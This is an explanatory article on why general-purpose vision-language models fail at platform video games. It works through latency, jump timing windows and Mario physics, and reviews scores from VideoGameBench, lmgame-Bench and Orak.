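# Video games as tests of foundation models: why timed jumps and moving hazards defeat them

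## How a general-purpose model plays a video game

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks rather than built for one. Some foundation models, called vision-language models, take images as well as text and answer in text, so they can in principle play a video game from screenshots. Researchers have tried this with old console games, browser games and small games they made for the purpose. Many of these tests include platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past gaps, enemies and moving obstacles.

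The scores look strange next to the same kind of model's performance on software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, rates models by the length of software task they have an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

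Models have done much worse at games that children play. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten popular games from the 1990s, including *Kirby's Dream Land* for the Game Boy, and none got past the very beginning of any game. Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tasks in Game Boy games, the best model averaged 49.3%. The models handled menus fairly well but had trouble walking up to an object or a character and starting an interaction. *PlaySuite* (2026) covers 5,734 games, and the fourteen open models it tested made meaningful progress on only a minority of them. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 9.0% of 100 short visual games run at their natural speed and highest difficulty.

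METR reports that on the software tasks AI systems complete, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A model can often write in one go what a programmer builds up through many small edits. It can skip few actions in a platform game, because the character needs new input every fraction of a second and the right input depends on where the moving obstacle is at that moment.

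### One turn of the loop

A vision-language model produces only text, so it cannot operate a game by itself. It needs a harness, software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The game runs in a web browser or in an emulator, a program that imitates an old console on a modern computer. Play proceeds in turns, each with the same steps.

Play starts with a frame, which is one screen image and also one step of the game's clock, usually a sixtieth of a second. The emulator's memory holds the exact position of every object in the game, but a strict harness keeps that information from the model. Zhang and colleagues give the model only the raw picture, with no labels or grid lines drawn over it. Other harnesses provide more information. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) includes an optional module that reads a puzzle game's internal state and writes it out as a table of text,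 with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". A model given this table doesn't have to find the box in a picture, so its score measures planning more than sight.

The harness next puts together a prompt containing a description of the game's goal and controls, the current frame, and some record of what has happened so far. The model needs this record because it retains nothing from one call to the next, and because a single image of a ball does not show which way the ball is going. Zhang and colleagues include the last few frames and a scratchpad, a page of notes that the model can rewrite after every step. In the shooting game *Doom II*, however, GPT-4o overwrote its notes when it reached a new area, lost the record of where it had been, and went back and forth between the same places.

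Anyone testing a model on a game must decide how much history to send it. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. Its default prompt holds the three most recent turns, plus the three most recent turns that changed the score or cost a life, each with its frames and the actions taken. This prompt is around 5,000 tokens, the word fragments and image pieces in which models process their input. When Fu and colleagues instead sent the full transcript, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, models tended to repeat the same series of actions whatever the new frames showed.

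The model now writes its answer, which in most harnesses is some reasoning followed by a command, such as "press_key space" in VideoGameBench. In AtariBench, it writes a short thought and then one to ten actions from a fixed list, such as moving left or firing.

The harness reads the answer and turns it into button presses. VideoGameBench holds a key down for a tenth of a second unless the model specifies another duration, such as two seconds for "up". AtariBench repeats each action for three frames of a game that runs at thirty frames a second, which is also a tenth of a second. If the answer isn't a valid command, the AtariBench harness presses nothing and the game continues.

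An action sequence is several timed button presses given in one answer. Sequences reduce the number of calls to the model. A 30-second run of AtariBench has room for 300 actions, which can take from 30 to 300 calls, depending on how many actions each answer contains. But the model must choose the later presses in a sequence before it sees what will be on the screen when they are carried out. Fu and colleagues point out that in the Atari game *Assault*, an enemy shot can hit the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. A model that has just sent ten actions, a full second of play, cannot dodge a shot that appears after it wrote them.

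Finally, the game advances, the emulator produces new frames, and the loop begins again. Some harnesses add a line of text about the result. AtariBench includes a message when the model gains or loses points or loses a life. This helps in games such as *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. After a miss, the screen can stay empty of balls until the player presses a button to serve the next one. If the model doesn't infer this from the picture, the game stalls.

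Most of these tests are zero-shot, meaning that the model plays without training on the game and without worked examples in the prompt. It may still get several attempts, but the model does not change between calls, so anything it carries over from a lost attempt must be in the notes or the history. The model may also have encountered the game before the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and video walkthroughs exist online for nearly every commercial game, and some of that material may be in the training data.

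Zhang and colleagues had a person play with only the information the models received, and that person completed the first levels of a few of the games.

### What the game does while the model writes

Latency, the time between a model seeing an image and its chosen action taking effect, runs to seconds for current models. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds per call for GPT-6.1 Sol at a setting that keeps its reasoning short, which is 366 frames at sixty frames a second. More reasoning takes more time. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test on the online battle game *League of Legends*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.67 seconds per request at high reasoning effort and 7.47 seconds at low effort.

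Zhao and colleagues separate two effects of this delay. First, the model acts on an old frame. If it receives the frame from time *t* and needs *ℓ* seconds to answer, its action reaches the game at time *t* + *ℓ*, when a bullet that was far off in the frame may already have arrived. Second, the delay limits how often the model can act. With one action per call, a model that needs six seconds to answer gets ten actions a minute. The same effect appears in *LOLPlay*, where Astra gave 27.1 responses per episode at high effort and 43.9 at low effort.

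All this assumes that the game keeps running while the model decides, which researchers call real-time mode. In paused mode, the game stops until the model has decided. Zhao and colleagues built a set of 120 browser games that run in either mode, so the difference between the two scores shows how much an agent's delay lowers its score (an agent is a model together with its harness). GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of Aggarwal and Welleck's games in real time and 75.0% in paused mode, so a game score means little unless the mode is reported with it.

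In paused mode, the game stops while the model chooses its next action. This makes the task more like a board game, but timing still matters. Once the model has answered, the obstacles move again for as long as the button press lasts, and a jump still has to begin at the right place. AtariBench pauses the game during each call to the model, which has to control the game in steps of a tenth of a second.

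Some setups fall between pausing the game for each call and running it in real time. Aggarwal and Welleck can slow a game's clock by up to 64 times without changing anything else. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during the call, measures how long the model took, and then runs the game forward by that amount before the action takes effect. A slow response therefore uses up game time, as it would in real-time mode.

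In some experiments the model writes every button press before the game starts. This works when a game always responds in the same way to the same input, because a list of button presses, one for each frame, then determines everything that happens. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way on several games. The model submits a complete list, the game runs it, and the model learns whether the character reached the goal and in how many frames, or else how far it got. Then it edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 rounds. Several models finished the opening level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game much like *Super Mario Bros.* When DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from a slow list that already worked, and could test up to 200 versions in each round, it came within 7% of the human record time. This is an impressive result for search and planning, but it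 has little bearing on whether a model can watch a moving platform and jump at the right moment, because the model needs no images and doesn't have to act in real time.

### Agents that practise a single game

Arthur Samuel published his work on a checkers program in 1959, and by 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had trained agents that mastered Atari games from the pixels on the screen. These agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives the game's score as a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Later systems of this kind reached superhuman play at Go and beat professional players at the team game *Dota 2*. The Atari agents needed a very large number of frames of practice and had to be trained separately for each game. The question about foundation models is how well they can play without that practice, using what they have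 learned from other data.

Specialist agents still beat general-purpose models wherever the two have been compared directly. Fu and colleagues found ready-made reinforcement-learning agents for 16 of their 20 Atari games, each trained only on the game it played. These agents took first place on 14 of the 16, against vision-language models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Newer models have come out since, so the margin may have shrunk, but the result shows that the games can be played from the screen much better than those models played them. The specialists had the advantage of practice, but a person who has never played *Breakout* understands within a minute or so that the paddle has to be where the ball comes down, and it was reasonable to expect something similar from a model with broad knowledge of games, physics and pictures.

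Researchers have given three explanations for why general-purpose models so often fail at video games. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that the strongest models fail mainly because they are too slow, so the game has changed by the time an action arrives. Fu and colleagues point to poor visual and motor skills, because the models they tested misjudged how objects were moving and chose bad actions even though the game paused while they decided. Zhao and colleagues argue that much of the fault lies in the harness, which usually lets a model act only once per call.

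## What a timed jump demands

A timed jump takes several steps, which people carry out without noticing. Slowness, poor skill and a bad harness would each disrupt a different step. Suppose a character is running towards a pit, with an enemy walking about on the far side. The player has to find the character, the edge of the pit and the enemy on the screen, and estimate how fast each is moving. The player then uses those speeds to predict where everything will be when the character lands, chooses how long to hold the jump button, and presses it on the right frame.

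### The timing window

The timing window is the consecutive frames in which pressing the button succeeds. For a stationary pit, the window's length depends on the character's running speed *v* in pixels per frame, its time in the air *T* in frames, and the pit's width *g* in pixels.

A jump covers *vT* pixels. A character that takes off *d* pixels before the edge lands *vT* − *d* pixels beyond it, and this has to be at least *g*. The character also has to take off while there is still ground under it, so *d* can't be negative. Any take-off point with

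0 ≤ *d* ≤ *vT* − *g*

will do. The character crosses this strip of ground at *v* pixels per frame, so dividing its length by *v* gives the window:

window = *T* − *g*/*v* frames.

Take a speed of 2 pixels a frame, 40 frames in the air and a gap of 48 pixels. The jump covers 80 pixels, which leaves a strip of 32 pixels to take off from, and the character spends 16 frames on it. At sixty frames a second that is 0.27 seconds. (The formula treats the character as a single point and puts both sides of the pit at the same height. In a real game the width of the character's feet adds a little.)

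A player with perfect eyesight and no delay would still miss about half its running jumps if it could decide only once every 30 frames and could not schedule a press for later. Its decisions would come half a second apart, roughly the interval at which VideoGameBench shows a model the result of its last action, and their timing would not depend on where the pit is. The chance that one falls inside a 16-frame window is 16/30, or about 53%. Otherwise, the character is too far from the edge at one decision and in the pit by the next. The player could avoid this by stopping short and shuffling into position. If it could decide at least once every 16 frames, it would never miss, even without stopping.

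The problem goes away if the player can schedule a press. Suppose the edge is 100 pixels away, so the character reaches it in 50 frames and the window runs from frame 34 to frame 50. The player can then write "keep running for 42 frames, then jump" and press in the middle of the window without looking again. VideoGameBench accepts timed sequences like this one. The player now has to measure the distance to the edge to within 16 pixels, because a larger error in either direction puts the press outside the window.

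### How long to hold the button

The formula treats *T* as given, but in many platform games the player sets it with every jump. *Super Mario Bros.* is the standard example, and hobbyists have documented its physics from the program code. SMBpedia's *Vertical Movement* lists the constants. A jump from a full run starts with an upward speed of 5 pixels a frame. While the player holds the button, gravity reduces that speed by about 0.16 every frame, so Mario rises for 32 frames and reaches a height of about 80 pixels, or five blocks. When the player lets go, or when Mario starts to fall, gravity rises to about 0.56, more than three times as strong. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./Notes* also describes weak gravity going up and strong gravity coming down. According to *JumpLab*, a program for studying how game characters jump, this difference is meant to let the player control the height and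 distance of a jump by how long they hold the button.

The calculation also needs the running speed. *Submission #5862* (MrWint, 2018), the notes to a record-setting run assembled frame by frame, gives 2.5 pixels per frame for running and 1.5 for walking. With these constants and the game's limit on falling speed, a running jump over a three-block gap (48 pixels) works out roughly as follows.

| Button held for | Time in the air | Distance covered | Timing window |
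|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 19 frames | 48 pixels | almost none |
| 6 frames | 28 frames | 70 pixels | 9 frames |
| 32 frames or more | 55 frames | 137 pixels | 36 frames |

The middle row shows a press of a tenth of a second, the VideoGameBench default. Even with a perfect reading of this gap, a model that sent a plain "jump" would have a quarter of the window that a full press gives. To get a wider window, it has to account for the effect of press length and specify a longer press.

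The length of a jump depends on running as well as on how long the player holds the jump button. According to SMBpedia's *Horizontal Movement*, Mario gets the higher speed limit only when the player holds a second button. Over a gap of six blocks, a running jump with a full press has a window of about 17 frames. At walking speed, the formula gives a negative window, so no press clears the gap.

Holding the button as long as possible isn't a safe rule either. A long jump can come down on an enemy when a short one would have landed in front of it, and a block overhead ends the rise at once. Very occasionally the length of the press has to be exact. MrWint describes a trick for slipping Mario into the floor that works only if the player holds the button for exactly 15 or 22 frames. Players don't need this trick to finish the game, and ordinary jumps are much more forgiving.

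*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a set of twelve commercial games adapted for language models, includes a Mario test that comes close to testing the jump alone. Mario always runs to the right, and the model only picks how high he jumps. It gets the positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies as text, so a bad score can't come from misreading an image.

The arithmetic of a timed jump is easy. MrWint wrote a simplified simulation of Mario's movement and had a program try every possible series of button presses for short stretches of a level, a search that an ordinary home computer could handle. The program started from exact positions and speeds, but a player looking at the screen has to estimate them.

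### Speed from still pictures

A single frame doesn't show motion, and this matters for jumps too. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point to the icebergs in *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps across rows of drifting ice. One frame doesn't show whether an iceberg is drifting left or right, and when to jump depends on the direction.

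A single frame does not show how objects are moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave their network the last four frames, shrunk and converted to grey, so that it could detect motion from the changes between them. Hausknecht and Stone examined the 49 Atari games that Mnih's group had used in a later study and could not find one in which four frames left out something the player needed.

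Instead of stacking frames, a network can carry a memory from each step to the next. Hausknecht and Stone built one that received a single frame at a time, and on average it played about as well as the stacked version. It scored far higher in *Frostbite* (2,875 against 519) but clearly lower in the shooting game *Beam Rider*. A vision-language model has no such memory, so it depends on the frames in its prompt.

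Those frames have to be the right distance apart. Speed is the change in position divided by the time between two frames, and the screen rounds every position to a whole pixel. Between neighbouring frames, an object moving at 1.5 pixels a frame therefore seems to move either 1 pixel or 2, an error of a third. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports an extreme case from the table-tennis game *Pong*. Its agent saw only the difference between successive frames, so a slow ball could vanish from the input by landing on exactly the same pixels twice. Skipping several frames between observations fixed this. But frames can also be too far apart. Mnih and colleagues showed their agent every fourth frame, which made the enemy lasers in *Space Invaders* invisible, because the lasers blink and were off in the frames the agent saw. Showing it every third frame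 made them visible.

For PC games in the paused version of VideoGameBench, Zhang and colleagues supply five screenshots taken a tenth of a second apart. At sixty frames a second, the first and last are 24 frames apart, so rounding positions to whole pixels changes a speed estimated from them by at most 0.04 pixels a frame. The estimate is very accurate if the model can locate the object to the pixel. If the model is off by up to five pixels in each screenshot, the error can reach 0.4 pixels a frame, about a quarter of Mario's walking speed.

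### Hazards that move while the model answers

An enemy works like a moving gap. In the formula, the speed at which the character and the enemy approach each other replaces the running speed, their combined width replaces the gap, and *T* becomes the number of frames the character spends higher than the enemy's head. Mourato and dos Santos (2010) use a similar method to estimate a level's difficulty in *Measuring Difficulty in Platform Videogames*. They count enemies as gaps and lengthen the jump to a moving platform by an amount that grows with the platform's speed.

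If a hazard approaches at *u* pixels a frame and the model takes *ℓ* frames to answer, the hazard is *uℓ* pixels from where the model saw it by the time the button is pressed. At 1.5 pixels a frame, a latency of three seconds (180 frames) gives 270 pixels. The Game Boy's screen is only 160 pixels wide, according to Pan Docs' *Game Boy Technical Data*, so an enemy that reaches the character as the press takes effect was not yet on screen in the picture the model saw. At the median latency of 6.1 seconds that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol, the enemy moves about 550 pixels, more than three screen widths.

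People have the same problem on a much smaller scale. Human reactions take 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Geometrically Compensating Effect of End-to-End Latency in Moving-Target Selection Games* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2019). In a quarter of a second, the same enemy moves about 22 pixels. Many popular phone games have timing windows shorter than a person's reaction time, so players have to watch the target coming and start the press before it arrives.

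A model can aim ahead in the same way, by adding *uℓ* to the object's old position, if it has an accurate figure for its latency and the object keeps moving as before. But the latency multiplies any error in the estimated speed. An error of 0.4 pixels per frame puts the prediction off by 72 pixels after 180 frames. If a call takes half a second longer than expected, an object moving at 1.5 pixels per frame travels another 45 pixels. At that speed, the 16-frame window from the earlier example allows an error of 12 pixels either way.

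Aiming ahead doesn't work for some hazards. The rotating bars of fire in Mario's castles turn steadily, so a patient player could work out a safe moment well in advance. But the flying fish in other levels appear at random positions and speeds, and a picture from three seconds earlier doesn't show them. On a Game Boy screen with the character in the middle, an enemy that comes in from the side at 1.5 pixels a frame arrives in 53 frames, or 0.9 seconds. A player with a longer latency can't respond in time, however good its judgement.

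### Twenty jumps in a row

A level consists of many jumps, and in most platform games one fatal miss sends the character back. If a player makes each jump with probability *p*, and the jumps are independent, the chance of making *n* in a row is *pⁿ*. A player who makes nine jumps out of ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of making twenty in a row. The player from the earlier example, who can decide only every 30 frames and clears each pit 53% of the time, would finish a level of twenty pits about three times in a million.

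Level scores are a poor guide to how well a player makes a single jump. Raising the success rate per jump from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing the level from 12% to 82%, while any rate below about 70% looks like complete failure. A model could therefore improve a great deal without its score changing, and then seem to learn the game suddenly.

Mourato and dos Santos applied the same multiplication to real levels of *Super Mario Bros.* They estimated that a regular player who gives up after one failed jump has a 10.8% chance of finishing the opening level. For a player who retries after every harmless failure, the estimate rises only to 44.6%, because some failures are fatal. Both estimates depend on constants the researchers tuned by hand. The method is better at ranking levels than at predicting how often players finish them. In tests with human players in another game, *Little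 Big Planet*, its predictions were often too low, and one setting predicted 57% for obstacles that people cleared 96% of the time.

Retries help, since a player with a 12% chance of success needs about eight attempts on average, and checkpoints help more. But this arithmetic assumes that misses are random. A model that mistakes a wide gap for a narrow one may jump short every time, however many retries it gets.

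### Delay and misjudgement

Lee and colleagues model the timing of a player's presses as a bell curve. The player succeeds when a press falls inside the window, and does worse if the curve shifts to one side or spreads out. A constant delay shifts the curve, as does a consistent misjudgement, such as always seeing the pit as farther away than it is. Poor judgement of distance and speed also spreads the curve.

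A constant delay and random scatter in timing have very different effects. If a player aims for the middle of the 16-frame window with a standard deviation of 4 frames, about 95% of the presses succeed. If every press then arrives 16 frames late, only about 2% succeed. If there is no delay but the standard deviation grows to 16 frames, 38% still succeed. A player who knows about the constant delay can cancel it by pressing 16 frames earlier, at least when the hazard is predictable, but can't correct for random scatter this way.

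In people, the average timing of presses and their spread are not quite separate. Lee and colleagues had 16 people press a button as a point of light crossed a marked region, and delayed the effect of the press by up to 200 milliseconds. The delay pushed the presses later, but it also widened their spread because people had less time to watch the light before committing to a press. Adding 60 to 80 milliseconds reduced the error rate from 51% to about 35%, because people tend to press too early and the delay brought their presses closer to the middle of the window. A delay of several seconds is far too long to help in this way.

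A player with perfect judgement whose every action takes effect three seconds late can still clear a pit, because the pit stays where it is and the run and jump can be scheduled in advance. The player can also handle a platform that moves back and forth on a regular cycle, but will lose to anything that appears or changes course within those three seconds. A player with no delay but poor judgement can react to a flying fish, yet may still fall into the pit by jumping too short or misjudging the distance to the edge. Pausing the game during each decision would help only the first player.

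## What the first benchmarks found on platform games

Three sets of tests from 2025 included platform games, and the models did badly in all of them. VideoGameBench (Zhang and colleagues) used *Kirby's Dream Land*, while *lmgame-Bench* and Orak (Park and colleagues) used *Super Mario Bros.* Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. They are still useful because the tests differed in which parts of a timed jump the model had to handle. In VideoGameBench, the model had to handle every part itself, working from the picture while the game ran. *lmgame-Bench* could add a written description of the picture. Orak gave the model exact positions, paused the game while it decided, and let it choose only the height of each jump.

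### The first minute of *Kirby's Dream Land*

VideoGameBench contains 23 games, 13 for developing agents and ten for testing them. Zhang and colleagues keep three of the test games secret on a private server so that nobody can design an agent specifically for them. Of the other seven, only *Kirby's Dream Land* is a platform game. The rest include the adventure game *Link's Awakening*, a racing game and the strategy game *Civilization*.

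The model must finish the whole game, but it may start again after losing. It gets the raw screen and a page of instructions. For *Kirby*, these explain the buttons, recommend that the player keep moving right, and warn that running into an enemy reduces health. The model gets no feedback during play on how well it is doing. In the real-time version, it receives a new frame half a second after each action.

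The paper is inconsistent about how long a button press lasts. The main text gives a default of a tenth of a second, but the instructions sent to the models for Game Boy games give about a quarter of a second. If the presses lasted a tenth of a second, the models were planning their moves with the wrong figure.

To measure progress automatically, Zhang and colleagues took pictures from YouTube walkthroughs at points every player has to pass, such as the start of a new stage. A program turns each picture into a perceptual hash, a string of bits that is similar for pictures that look alike. It also hashes every frame of the model's game and counts how many bits differ from each checkpoint's hash. If the difference is within a set limit, usually 12 bits but six to eight for *Kirby*, the model has reached that checkpoint. The model's score is the time at which its furthest checkpoint appears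 in the walkthrough, as a percentage of the walkthrough's length.

The *Kirby* walkthrough lasts about 19 minutes. The first checkpoint comes roughly 55 seconds in and is worth 4.8%, so a score of 0% means the model did not get through the first minute. In some other games, a model can make much more progress and still score 0%. The first checkpoint in the racing game is winning a race, and the only one in *Civilization* is winning the entire game, so a model could play *Civilization* sensibly for hours without scoring.

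Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best overall score, 0.48%. Both reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby* and no other checkpoint in any of the ten games. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.09% for obtaining its first creature in *Pokémon Crystal*, and the other four models scored zero. Each model played each game only once because the runs were expensive, but Gemini's result looks reliable. In five further runs of *Kirby*, it reached the first checkpoint four times and never reached the second.

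Fu and colleagues object that most models make too little progress on VideoGameBench for the test to distinguish between them, and they blame the games' extreme complexity. Complexity can't be the whole reason in *Kirby*, because the models stopped long before most of it appears. The wide spacing of the checkpoints is probably a bigger reason.

*Kirby* is also a lenient test of jumping. According to the instructions, Kirby can float indefinitely if the player keeps pressing jump, so crossing a pit doesn't require a press on the right frame. He can take several hits before losing a life. A model that gets stuck in the first minute therefore has problems beyond timed jumps.

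The researchers tested the interface themselves, seeing only the latest frame and waiting at least half a second between actions, and reached the first checkpoint in both *Kirby* and *Doom II*. This shows that a person can play that far with these pictures and controls at a half-second delay, but not that a player who needs several seconds to respond could do the same.

### What pausing the game changed

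Zhang and colleagues call their paused version VideoGameBench Lite and use it to test models on *Kirby*, *Doom II* and *Link's Awakening*. The best score was 1.6%, more than three times the best score in real time, and they describe every model as performing considerably better.

The average scores of the two leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose from 0.48% to 1.6% only because they were averaged over three games instead of ten. Both models scored 4.8% on *Kirby* and zero on every other game, with and without the pause. GPT-4o did improve, from 0% to 4.8% on *Kirby*. The other four models scored zero in both versions.

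Because the checkpoints are far apart, the researchers also manually compared each model's furthest point with the walkthrough. The table gives these finer scores for *Kirby* and the matching times in the 19-minute walkthrough.

| Model | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.07% (58 seconds) | 5.42% (62 seconds) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.07% (58 seconds) | 5.07% (58 seconds) |
| GPT-4o | 2.89% (33 seconds) | 5.07% (58 seconds) |
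| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.89% (33 seconds) | 3.50% (40 seconds) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.89% (33 seconds) | 2.89% (33 seconds) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.45% (28 seconds) | 2.45% (28 seconds) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.10% (24 seconds) | 2.89% (33 seconds) |

With the pause, GPT-4o got 25 seconds further into the game. Three other models gained between four and nine seconds, and three gained nothing. Averaged over the same three games in both versions, the finer scores rose considerably only for GPT-4o, from 1.22% to 1.99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 2.03% to 2.15%, and Claude's from 2.02% to 2.07%.

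Even GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret, because the model played each version only once. Gemini's repeated runs show that a model can miss the first checkpoint on one attempt and reach it on the next. The button presses may also have differed in length, since the instructions for the paused version give half a second per press instead of a quarter.

In real time, three models stopped at the same point, 33 seconds into the walkthrough, and two others both stopped at 58 seconds. It looks as if particular obstacles defeated them, because random slips would probably have scattered their stopping points more.

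### Targets that stay still

Slow responses matter much less in a game where nothing moves until the player acts. Zhang and colleagues made three simple practice games of this kind to find out which basic skills the models lacked, and gave each model 250 actions per game.

In the first test, the model has to click a green circle ten times, and the circle reappears somewhere else after each hit. The circle has a radius of 40 pixels on a field of 640 by 400 pixels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit all ten. GPT-4o hit three, Llama 4 Maverick and the larger Qwen model hit one each, and the other two models hit none.

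A player who clicked random points would hit two or three circles in 250 actions, because the circle covers about 2% of the field and each attempt takes two actions, one to move the pointer and one to click. GPT-4o did about as well, and four models did worse, which can happen if a model keeps clicking the same wrong spot.

The circle's radius is a sixteenth of the field's width, or 10 pixels on a Game Boy screen. That is close to the accuracy required for the running jump in the earlier example. The two best models could evidently locate a lone bright circle that precisely. But they could also see where a click had landed and correct it, whereas a player who jumps too late usually can't correct the mistake.

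In the second game, the model has to drag a red circle to a green one along a line drawn on the screen. The game has ten levels, and the line in the first is straight and horizontal. Claude completed only that level, and the other six models completed none.

The third game has ten small mazes, in which the model moves a red square to a green one with the arrow keys. Every maze can be solved in fewer than ten steps, so 250 actions leave plenty of room for mistakes. Claude solved eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash six, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger Qwen model five each, GPT-4o three, Llama two and the smaller Qwen model one. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more mazes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it had clicked none of the ten circles and Gemini 2.5 Pro had clicked them all, so accurate pointing and finding a route seem to be separate skills.

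One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the controls did not make the tasks impossible. The controls may still be easier for a person than for a model, because a person can see where to drag without writing down coordinates.

### Walking down, whatever the position

Zhang and colleagues also searched the play logs for typical mistakes. *Link's Awakening* begins in a house with a door at the bottom of the screen. Every model wrote that the door was there and then pressed "down" repeatedly, wherever the character was standing. This walks him into a wall unless he is directly above the door.

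Zhang and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, a name they take from BALROG, an earlier set of game tests for language models. It means that a model can describe what needs to be done but then carries out the wrong actions. They argue that errors in reading the screen can't fully explain it. The prompt included earlier frames and actions, which showed that pressing "down" changed nothing. In one run, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that the door was below and to the left of the character, but it kept pressing "down" and stayed on the same screen for the rest of the run.

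The Llama example is good evidence for the gap. The other cases are less clear, because "the door is at the bottom of the screen" is true but leaves out how far the door is to the left or right of the character, which the player needs to know. A model that never worked this out lacked some of the knowledge as well as the right action. The paper gives examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show how often each kind of mistake occurred.

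Some of the other failures look more like problems with vision. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept shooting at a dead enemy until it ran out of ammunition, writing that the enemy was still alive and that it needed to adjust its aim. Its instructions included a note that enemies that don't move are probably dead. In *Link's Awakening*, GPT-4o stood next to a man whom the player has to talk to before leaving the house. It pressed the talk button and assumed the conversation had started, although no dialogue appeared. Later it tried to leave as if they had talked.

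Poor notes also caused problems. After GPT-4o obtained its first creature in *Pokémon Crystal*, it overwrote its notes with a plan for leaving the building, erasing the record that it had the creature and the errand it was supposed to run.

All of these mistakes could also happen in a slow game, because the door and the man stay where they are and the enemy is dead. These mistakes also limit what the low scores can show about timing, since a model that can't get out of the first room never reaches most of the hazards.

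### Distance in *Super Mario Bros.*

A score based on distance rises with every step, so it can distinguish between players who would all get 0% if progress were measured by widely spaced checkpoints. *lmgame-Bench* scores *Super Mario Bros.* by how far Mario travels to the right, added up over all levels until he has lost three lives. *Super Mario Bros.* is the only platform game of the six games in the benchmark. Four of the others take place on grids, which Fu and colleagues criticise because a puzzle on a grid involves no speeds or trajectories.

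Ten of the 13 models in the paper accept images, so they could play Mario. The game runs through an interface modelled on Gym, a standard toolkit for training game-playing agents. In Gym, a game normally moves forward only when the agent sends an action.

*lmgame-Bench* tested the models with and without a fuller harness. For Mario, this harness uses OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to describe the important objects on the screen in words. It also supplies a record of recent situations and actions, with o3's comments on what went wrong. The descriptions depend on how well o3 reads the screen, whereas in the grid puzzles the harness supplies exact positions.

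| Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (one run) | 1,955 | 3,445 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,991 | 2,126 |
| GPT-4o | 1,028 | 2,047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,025 | 1,498 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 786 | 1,469 |
| o4-mini | 1,348 | 1,448 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,430 | 1,419 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,541 | 1,395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,540 | 1,268 |
| o1 (one run) | 1,434 | 855 |
| Random baseline | 987 | |

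A player that presses buttons at random scores 987. Without the harness, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely above this baseline and Llama scored below it. Most of the other scores lie between about 1,300 and 2,100. All except those for o1 and o3 are averages of three runs, which varied a great deal.

The flag at the end of the opening level is roughly 200 blocks, or 3,200 pixels, from the start. If the scores are in pixels and count each stretch of ground once, the random player covered about 31% of the level, most models covered between a third and two thirds, and o3 with the harness got slightly past the end.

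The benchmark's phrase "cumulative horizontal distance" could mean that ground Mario covers again after losing a life counts a second time. If so, the scores look worse. With three lives, a score of 1,500 would mean an average of 500 pixels per life, less than a sixth of the level, and o3 would have averaged about 1,150, a little over a third. Comparing the models with the random player is safer than turning the scores into percentages of the level, because the random player also had three lives. Most models got further than the random player, but usually not twice as far.

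The harness didn't reliably help in Mario. It raised the average score by 289, or 19%, but six models improved and four got worse, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The improvement was statistically significant in each of the other five games. The paper attributes the weaker result to Mario performance still depending mainly on the model's own vision. Another likely reason is that a description in words is less precise than the exact positions available in the grid puzzles.

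The o3 result is by far the best, but it comes from one run. OpenAI's GPT-5, a later and generally stronger model, scored 1,432 in Mario on the *lmgame-Bench* leaderboard in December 2025, less than half of o3's score. In *Tetris*, however, it scored twice as high as o3 (84 against 42). The version of *lmgame-Bench* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 lists reading the game state from images and reasoning about space and time among the models' weaknesses.

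### Positions instead of pictures

Park and colleagues removed most of these difficulties in their Mario test. Their program compares the screen with stored pictures of every type of brick, pipe and enemy, and writes out each object's coordinates. The model answers with a number from 0 to 6, where 0 means keep walking and 6 is the highest jump. The score is the distance Mario covers before he dies, as a percentage of the distance to the flag in the opening level. Each model gets 20 attempts of up to 100 decisions.

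According to the appendix on *Super Mario*, the researchers also paused the game during each call to the model. The main text lists it as one of three games in Orak that need pausing. Slow answers therefore can't have lowered these scores.

| Player | Share of the level covered |
|---|---|
| Human novices | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% |
| o3-mini | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 32.0% |
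| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 31.8% |
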